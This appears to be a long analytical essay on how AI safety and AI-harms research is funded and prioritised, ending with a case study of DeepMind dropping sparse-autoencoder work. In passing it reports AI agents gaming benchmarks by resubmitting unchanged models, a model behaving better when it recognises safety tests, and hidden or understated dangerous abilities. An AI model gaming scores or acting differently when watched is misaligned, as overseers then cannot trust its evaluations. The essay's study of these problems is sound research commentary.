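*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. The principle is sound, but it would also justify attention to many other imaginable disasters. A funder still needs evidence that a particular project would reduce the risk.

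Some grantmakers reason much as Judge A does. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by a grantmaker who thinks that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and that current methods will produce one by default. The grantmaker therefore looks only for projects that might delay or prevent this outcome. Someone who thought the catastrophe very unlikely could reject most of the same applications.

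### What low funding indicates

A field scores higher on the formula if it has little money. This makes sense if funders support the best projects first, so that each further dollar achieves less. That assumption can fail in a new field, where early money may go into tools that produce results only later, as with the little-studied genes.

A more serious difficulty is that funding may be low because other funders considered the question and decided it was not worth much. A $10 million field scores ten times as high on neglectedness as a $100 million field, but this advantage disappears if a funder also infers from the field's small size that the problem is probably only a tenth as important. How much low funding should count against a question depends on who made the earlier decisions. If several well-informed funders rejected it for reasons they can state, that is fairly strong evidence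 against it. The lack of money is much weaker evidence if nobody considered the question, or if those who did had a stake in the answer.

For AI safety, surveys of specialists provide a partial check. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68 percent of machine learning researchers thought the field should give AI safety higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The shortage of safety research therefore did not simply reflect specialists thinking it worthless. But the 2021 survey defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Many respondents may have been thinking of everyday reliability rather than extinction, and differences in definition may explain some of the increase. Respondents could also favor more safety research without having to give anything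 up.

### Who pays for what in 2026

Even if existential risk was clearly underfunded in 2021, funding has since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

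These figures weaken the argument from neglectedness. If this one funder's portfolio were the whole field, a $10 million grant would have enlarged it by 6 percent at the 2024 level but by only 1 percent at the 2026 level. To make up the difference, the work funded by each further grant would have to be about six times as important or tractable. Coefficient Giving now believes that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, which would make the work more urgent, but this reason will not persuade people who reject the forecast.

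Money may no longer be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time limits it most, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have very few advisers to vet projects. A recruiter has a reason to emphasize such a shortage, but if the description is right, the field now lacks research capacity more than sponsors, and extra money will achieve little until more people can do the work.

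Funding for research on present harms is harder to total, because many universities, advocacy groups and public agencies contribute to it, and people disagree about what belongs in the category. A June 2026 call for proposals gives some idea of the scale at one funder. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the call as offering $10 million to $30 million from Coefficient Giving for research, policy and related work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That is 1 to 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding this year, though it may support similar work through other programs.

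This contrast does not show that spending on existential risk took money from people in need today. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving has also committed $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to programs recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. About $1 billion of this is for 2026, so global health is receiving roughly as much as technical AI safety. The funder evidently cares about present suffering, but it may think that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than studying biased software. If so, it has given research on biased software lower priority for a reason that others can check.

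Governments fund a different mix of work on existential risk and present harms. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, describes the European Union's AI Office and the American and British institutes that test advanced models as small teams. The EU office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced AI in August 2026, while the other two depend on voluntary cooperation. In June, President Trump ordered the US government to evaluate models' cyber capabilities before their release. Hacking is already a problem and could become catastrophic, so spending on these tests does not clearly belong to either side of the dispute.

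### Donors with a stake in AI

The critics are right that some of the largest donors have money in AI. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors gave over $200 million in 2025. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient Giving also holds AI investments and plans to give some of the proceeds to a charity that provides mosquito nets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose heavily if AI companies' valuations collapsed.

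The connection is likely to grow. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

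Donors who own shares in AI companies might avoid funding research that embarrasses those companies. This is a reason to examine their choices, but ownership alone does not show that the shares affected them. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. This is only weak evidence of independence, because OpenAI itself had brought Redwood in. A better test would be whether donors support work meant to slow or stop the companies they own shares in, and whether they reject such proposals more often than others of similar quality.

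### How far the two agendas overlap

The dispute would matter less if the same research served both purposes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that much of it does. In November 2023 they searched two indexes of academic literature for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, added 117 by tracing citations from influential papers, and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which cause errors in ordinary systems. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, such as an AI system that resists correction or tampers with its own reward signal. This group included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

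Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction. They are right that some methods are useful to both camps. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, could help an auditor find bias and help a developer find dangerous aims.

The review's search was bound to favor engineering, because it included "robust", a standard term in papers about noisy data, but not words such as "fairness", "discrimination" or "surveillance". The review also excluded papers on a particular application that offered no broader lessons, which could rule out an audit of a single hiring program. It is therefore better evidence that existential safety overlaps with reliability engineering than that it overlaps with the research Gebru or Kaltheuner wants. It also omits most preprints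 and all discussion on online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. It counts papers only up to 2023, so it cannot show where the recent money went.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of today's AI can make existential risks worse, including risks that do not come from AI. If this is true, work on present harms has a benefit that the table left out. Suppose the discrimination project also removed one-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe. Judge A would add 10 units to its score, for a total of 12, and would prefer it to the control project. If it removed only one ten-thousandth, the total would be 3 and the ranking would not change. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so nobody yet knows which case is more realistic.

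### Whether resilience is the most neglected defense

Another claim of neglect applies to both agendas. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the "most neglected component" of society's defenses against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, even when dangerous capabilities are widely available. They expect powerful models to remain easy to obtain, so they do not want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

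*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives some support to this view, observing that many existing approaches try to identify a model's harmful capabilities and then change how developers build or release it. An earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, explains that resilience to misuse may be urgent even if businesses adopt AI slowly, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for a large organization to change its procedures.

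Whether resilience is the *most* neglected defense depends on what counts as resilience. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026, and some protections against pandemics would work whether or not AI had helped design the pathogen. If such grants and ordinary spending on computer security count, resilience is much better funded than if only projects designed for AI count. Kapoor and colleagues made the claim while announcing a research organization that will work on resilience, so they have something to gain from the gap, much as the founders of urban ecology did. They may still be right, but a funder would need a definition of resilience and spending totals before relying on the comparison.

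Funders who disagree about the future can still agree to fund resilience. Judge A might support better hospital defenses against cyberattacks because they would help in a catastrophe, and Judge B might support them because criminals already attack hospitals.

### Questions of fact, forecasts and values

Better evidence could settle whether grants for existential risk displaced other research. A study could follow a group of foundations over time and check whether those that began funding existential risk then gave less to work on discrimination, surveillance or labor than similar foundations that did not. It would have to track researchers as well as money, since a graduate who takes a well-paid job in AI safety is not available to study surveillance. Whether a company refused to study a danger because it feared the result is also a question of fact, and its internal records would be better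 evidence than its executives' speeches about extinction.

Evidence can inform a forecast of the probability of a catastrophe, but funders have to act before they know the outcome, and a single event can't show whether 10 percent was a better estimate than 0.1 percent. The two judges could still narrow their disagreement by stating in advance what each expects over the next year or two, for example in tests of whether AI systems resist being shut down. They could also work out the break-even probability first, since they may already agree on which side of it the true figure lies.

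Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. People differ over how much future generations count, and over whether a small chance of saving billions is worth more than certain help for a few. Some also think that victims of discrimination have a claim to help even if helping them would not do the most good overall. The ideal deliberators of Kitcher's well-ordered science would face the same questions. A funder using the formula also answers some of them when it chooses a number for importance.

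## What AI companies' safety research leaves out

Outsiders rarely see AI companies' internal records, so they can't check directly whether the companies avoid questions whose answers could delay a product or lose them a lawsuit. Two teams have instead counted what the companies publish, and a third has asked specialists which research most deserves funding.

### Eighty papers from three companies

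*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical work that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and it sorts the papers into categories by title and abstract.

Four categories made up 86 percent of the total. The largest, with 31 papers, was human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, 10 dealt with unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 tested models for dangerous properties. Only one paper used "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. No paper was mainly about multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise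 when AI systems interact.

Delaney and colleagues then asked how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. A company gains from work on human feedback because the training that stops a chatbot from insulting people also makes it more helpful. It gains little from work on model organisms, because showing how a model can become deceptive gives lawmakers a reason to regulate the company and may make a court more likely to find it negligent if an accident follows.

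The counts fit these incentives, but not perfectly. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms research despite the legal risk. Anthropic also wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues think its values and history may explain this better than commercial pressure does.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is also misleading. Google DeepMind had published papers on tests of how well AI agents cooperate, but the search missed them because their titles lacked the right keywords or their first authors worked elsewhere.

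### Harms after release

A larger count covers harms that appear once people are using a product. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help class 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper, so one with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

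Safety research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. But the companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left most research on bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words connected with risks after release. Only 4 percent of company papers were on such topics, which they call severe neglect, but the figure for universities was only 6 percent.

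The comparison is more informative topic by topic. After the adjustment for authorship, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, or 0.43 company papers for each university paper. Multiplying the university count for a topic by 0.43 gives the number of papers the companies would have written if they had devoted the same share of their papers to it as the universities did.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' share |
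|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Advertising, hiring and similar uses | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Effects on behavior | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |

The companies devoted about a third as large a share of their research to misinformation as the universities did, but twice as large a share to accuracy. Research on accuracy improves the product, because customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up, whereas research on misinformation mostly protects people other than the customers. This suggests that commercial incentives matter more than a general lack of interest in what happens after release. The gap in medicine may have a more innocent explanation, since several of the universities have medical schools.

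Companies and universities did about equally little research on how AI affects people's behavior. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Companies hold the records of how people use their products over time, while outside researchers have to work with press reports and small or outdated collections of chats. If the universities lacked the data, their neglect is not independent evidence that the question is unimportant or too hard, even though they have no chatbot to sell.

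The counts for individual topics are rough because they depend on keywords. The keywords for behavior include "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "companion" or "loneliness", and those for medicine include "clinician" but not "patient". The classification of testing papers is also uncertain, because the two AI models that Strauss and colleagues used to sort them left many unclassified. The models classified only 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with released systems. The split was similar for companies and universities, so both favor studying systems before release.

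Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for both. All four belong to the AI Disclosures Project, so the research gap supports their case.

### Unpublished research

Neither count includes research that companies keep to themselves, and there may be a lot of it. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety method can also make a model more capable, which gives a company reason to hide it from rivals. Describing a defense may also help attackers get around it, and sometimes researchers don't want to do the work of writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a newspaper report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons.

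A company may therefore know a good deal about how its chatbot affects lonely users without having published anything. In that case the research has been done, and making the company disclose it would be better than paying someone to repeat it.

Delaney and colleagues try to allow for unpublished work by assuming that companies do more of whatever benefits them. That assumption is sensible for a funder deciding where its money might be redundant. But their analysis can't be used to show that companies follow their interests, because it assumes that they do.

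### Which gaps specialists think are worth filling

A small number of papers could simply mean that a topic has little promise. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey multiplied the two averages:

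promise = average importance × average tractability

Multi-agent security, for instance, scored 4.57 for importance and 4.00 for tractability. Multiplying these gives a promise score of 18.3 out of a possible 25, the eighth highest.

Tractability here is defined relative to a fixed sum of money, so the score needs no separate term for neglectedness. But the ratings measure how strongly respondents agree, not how much good they expect. A respondent who expects research to save a thousand lives and one who expects it to save a billion may both answer "strongly agree". A funder can therefore use the scores to put areas in a rough order, but not to work out how much better one area is than the next.

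Even the order of the areas could easily have been different. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated only areas they knew. The top-ranked area, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have, received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. One more importance rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth. Most of the people invited had also written papers on the areas being ranked, so many respondents were probably rating their own subject.

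Still, the survey suggests that multi-agent safety is a real gap that specialists want filled. Three areas of it ranked seventh, eighth and eleventh, based on six or seven ratings each. Universities neglected it less than companies did, since Delaney and colleagues describe it as an approach that academics and civil society groups were already exploring. The results would not obviously cost a company money either, because customers will want AI agents that work well with other agents. But when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing it. Testing the systems together also requires competitors to cooperate. These weak incentives are enough to explain the gap without assuming that companies fear what the research would find, and a government or charity could reasonably pay for the work.

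Companies' limited research on hidden abilities is more suspicious. A model may be able to do something dangerous but perform badly when tested for it. Detecting such abilities ranked sixth and received 16 ratings on each question, more than any other area. Academics and nonprofit groups had published on it, so it was evidently possible to study. But finding a hidden ability could bring regulation or delay a release, and O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may have an incentive to understate what their models can do. They suggest that companies may underinvest for this reason, though they acknowledge that some, including Anthropic, have worked on the problem. To show that the incentive matters, we would need to know whether companies search as hard for hidden abilities in models they are about to sell as in models they built only for research.

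The survey left out social and policy questions by design, so it can't be used in the same way for addictive chatbots or misinformation, and it doesn't help funders choose between technical safety and most research on present harms.

### How often experts agree

Expert ratings are useful only if another group of experts would give similar ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, many in answer to questions drawn from real proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

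Before the discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Afterward, they agreed 68 percent of the time on judgments in which the scorer felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would choose the same proposal in 77 percent of the 92 remaining pairs of proposals, and in 83 percent of the 50 pairs in which one other person had scored both proposals.

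The 77 percent figure therefore applies to the easier comparisons, and funders often face harder ones. The survey's 15 most promising areas all had average importance scores between 4 and 5, so no two were more than a point apart. Averages over several people are more reliable than one person's score, and broad areas may be easier to compare than individual proposals. But a funder shouldn't give much weight to the difference between seventh place and eleventh. If a company ranks a safety project lower than its critics do, the reason may just be that it asked different experts.

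Researchers can also agree and be wrong. Those who trained in the same places may share a mistaken view, and Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals to see which succeeded.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Former employees have accused OpenAI of discouraging research it did not like. OpenAI employs economists who study how AI affects work. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarizes a December 2025 report in the magazine WIRED of claims that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that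 at least one other member of the team had also left.

According to METR, the AI evaluation organization where Cunningham now works, Cunningham co-wrote the team's research on how people use ChatGPT, and so had direct knowledge of the team. People also have less reason to exaggerate in a message to colleagues than in a public campaign. But the public knows about the message only through unnamed sources. If managers did limit publishing, they may have wanted to suppress bad news, or they may have worried about weak methods or customers' private data.

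About a year earlier, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which had included the economists, and moving the staff elsewhere in the company. The change may have affected who approved their work, but like the sugar foundation's reorganization, it is weak evidence of motive.

OpenAI describes the team differently. *The “How” and “Why”* explains how the economists choose their subjects, which include layoffs. It also says that they are a small team inside an AI company and cannot be the only source of truth. OpenAI brings in outside economists part-time and says it supports "independent inquiry". These are statements of policy, and they don't settle whether managers blocked particular studies.

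The team has since published some unwelcome estimates. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, estimates that 18 percent of American jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 percent are in occupations where employment may fall although people will still be needed. Richmond did not treat a human worker as necessary just because customers prefer to deal with a person, as many do in customer service. This choice leaves more jobs classed as at risk, which probably made the result look worse for the company.

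The report is evidence against a complete ban on bad news, but it appeared after the dispute, when OpenAI had a reason to show that it would publish such findings. Unfavorable numbers can also help a company if other forecasts are worse. An article carried by Morningstar presented the report as an answer to gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk.

The missing evidence is a list of the studies that the economists proposed or drafted, with a record of who changed or stopped each one and why. If managers had blocked six of ten drafts with bad news for AI but only one of ten with good news, that would strongly support the charge, unless the unfavorable drafts were weaker. Independent economists could check that by reading all twenty. If managers had blocked four of each, the company would look cautious but not biased. The comparison would still miss studies that nobody proposed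 because they expected a refusal, and finding those would require interviews with current and former staff.

### Whether a shortage of talent still explains the gaps

An AI company can also say it has too few qualified people, but for some safety problems this explanation has recently become much weaker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehavior to correct in small open models. These included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. All ten already had benchmarks, or standard tests that produce a score.

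For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

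A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum score of 1 would achieve half of the possible improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a method that produced no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked methods also improved the models on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

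Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 AI safety researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the computers that trained the models. At the researchers' rate of $150 an hour, eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200.

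The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. A company that does not work on a well-measured problem can therefore no longer say convincingly that nobody is available to do it. It may have other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a belief that the problem does not matter much.

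Some of the ten problems are close to topics that Strauss and colleagues found neglected, including social bias and false statements. However, a benchmark for bias measures what a model writes in a test, not whether employers who use the model turn away qualified applicants. More agents would not help answer that question without data on how employers use the model.

Lack of talent is a better explanation for the neglect of problems that are hard to score. People still have to choose or build the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare kinds of misbehavior often have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes.

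It is also harder to check the agents' work without a reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. The paper does not measure how often this happens. But even when agents' work was scored on benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

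Agents are not yet good at deciding what to study either. In TASTE, the best AI model chose the same proposal as the human experts only 60 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI models with papers that scientists in the same fields went on to publish. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The study concludes that these were probably weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. This is some evidence that researchers often have good reasons for leaving an idea alone, although experts may also underrate unfamiliar ideas. Carrying out a random sample of the low-rated proposals would help show whether the experts were right.

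For now, research on problems that are hard to score depends on experienced people, and a company may truthfully say that it can't find enough of them. But as with ME/CFS, the shortage may result from low spending. Five respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to better tests of dangerous abilities was a lack of money to pay top talent. A company that blames a shortage should be able to show which jobs it advertised, what it offered to pay and how many good applicants it turned away.

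## Sparse autoencoders: an AI research line dropped for stated reasons

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its reasons for giving lower priority to *sparse autoencoders*, a tool for looking inside AI models. The team and much of its field had put a great deal of effort into the tool.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model contains many layers of *neurons*, small units of calculation. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on a single number, its *activation*. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but do not know why it leads to the model's behavior.

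Researchers who tried the obvious approach, interpreting a network one neuron at a time, often found that the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to have nothing in common. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to such mixtures. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

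A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's activations at one point as a combination of a few patterns, chosen from a dictionary that may hold anywhere from 16,000 to a million:

reconstruction = strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

For any given text, nearly all the strengths are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. In one common version, training adjusts the dictionary to minimize:

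loss = (distance between activations and reconstruction)² + λ × number of latents in use

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one recognizable concept. But the formula does not measure whether it does, and nobody has a list of the model's real concepts to check the latents against, so a low loss does not show that the method has worked.

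### The test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) described their solution to this problem in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards).

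The simpler tool was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers fit the weights to examples labeled harmful or harmless. The team compared this with probes that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the linear probe to do well on requests like those it had trained on, but the latent probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

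They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and set aside 3,850 others, with different jailbreaks, as the unfamiliar set. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The score was the probability that a probe would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could separate even the training examples properly. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction, and it scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than the probe fitted to the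 original activations. Evidently the reconstruction had lost some of the model's information about harmful intent.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page. They tested whether adding probes built on latents to a set of five standard methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of data and scored it on another. With plenty of balanced data, the new probes were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also gave no consistent benefit when examples were scarce, unevenly split between the two answers, or mislabeled.

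This check was not fully independent, because two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team. But the five do not seem to have been looking for a failure. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare against.

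### The team's reasons and reservations

Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited other groups' failed attempts to remove knowledge from models and steer their behavior, known defects in the latents, and a shortage of convincing successes. They suspected the field had invested too much in the method, and decided to stop prioritizing research on improving it.

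The team published several doubts about this conclusion. Harmful intent might not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. The team also found it hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. And the comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team clean up its data, which benefited the rival probe. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this kept the probe from learning the same false clue.

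Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test did not measure what the team wanted to know. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might still do no better on unfamiliar data. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe should ignore. The team replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. The team added that its members disagreed about how much weight the test deserved.

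Marks's objection is good, and it weakens the result as evidence about whether the latents are real concepts. It weakens the case for the decision to drop the research less, because that decision rested on whether the method was useful enough to justify the resources it required.

### Why the decision looks legitimate

The Sugar Association took some 47 years to explain why Project 259 ended, while the DeepMind team published its reasons and data along with its decision. Its main reason was tractability, since more work on autoencoders seemed unlikely to bring useful understanding much closer. The team still called interpreting a model's concepts a crucial problem and said what would make it return to the method, such as progress on the known defects.

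The test could also have favored sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, so a good result would have justified its past work. The team did not register its prediction in advance, so we have only its later report of what it predicted, but researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that turned out wrong.

Other groups could continue this work, and the team helped them. McDougall, Conmy and four colleagues (2025), all of whom had signed the March post, released a new set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, citing a surge of work that used such autoencoders. A company that wanted to keep a question unanswered would be unlikely to release tools for answering it.

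Outsiders still can't see the discussions inside Google, the team's budget or whether managers had asked for quicker results. Google sells AI models, and a detector of harmful requests that takes little compute helps protect a product right away, while a method that finds unexpected behavior could delay one. Those incentives would favor probes even if autoencoders had been somewhat better. Outsiders also can't repeat the test exactly, because some of the unfamiliar requests came from an internal Google dataset.

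The team's new plans are some evidence against a commercial motive, because they included studying models deliberately trained to deceive, work that companies gain little from publishing. But a list of plans does not show where the money went. The failure of autoencoders on one task also doesn't show that the new work deserved the effort, since that depends on what it would achieve.

### Those who carried on

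Some researchers kept trying to improve the method. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text alone and found that they reconstructed the model's activity better than ones trained on general text. This addresses one complaint, but DeepMind's team had come to distrust reconstruction as a measure. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga argued that autoencoders are worth pursuing because they remain the best attempt so far at finding a model's concepts, but admitted that they had been no help in agarriga's own research.

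In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reviewed the team's decision. The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it had worked on making reconstructions more accurate without knowing how useful a given improvement was. It also said autoencoders had helped with discovery, since researchers had used them to help extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But it said simpler methods usually do better when people already know what they are looking for.

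Its example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0 percent of certain safety tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The pattern that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without an autoencoder.

A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected to judging research by its use on present tasks. The commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that demanding results within ten years would exclude the most important discoveries. This is a real drawback of DeepMind's approach, but the same argument could be made for almost any unsuccessful project, so a funder cannot use it to decide which ones to keep.

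Later evidence has mostly supported the team's pessimism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9 percent of those features.

### The return to individual neurons

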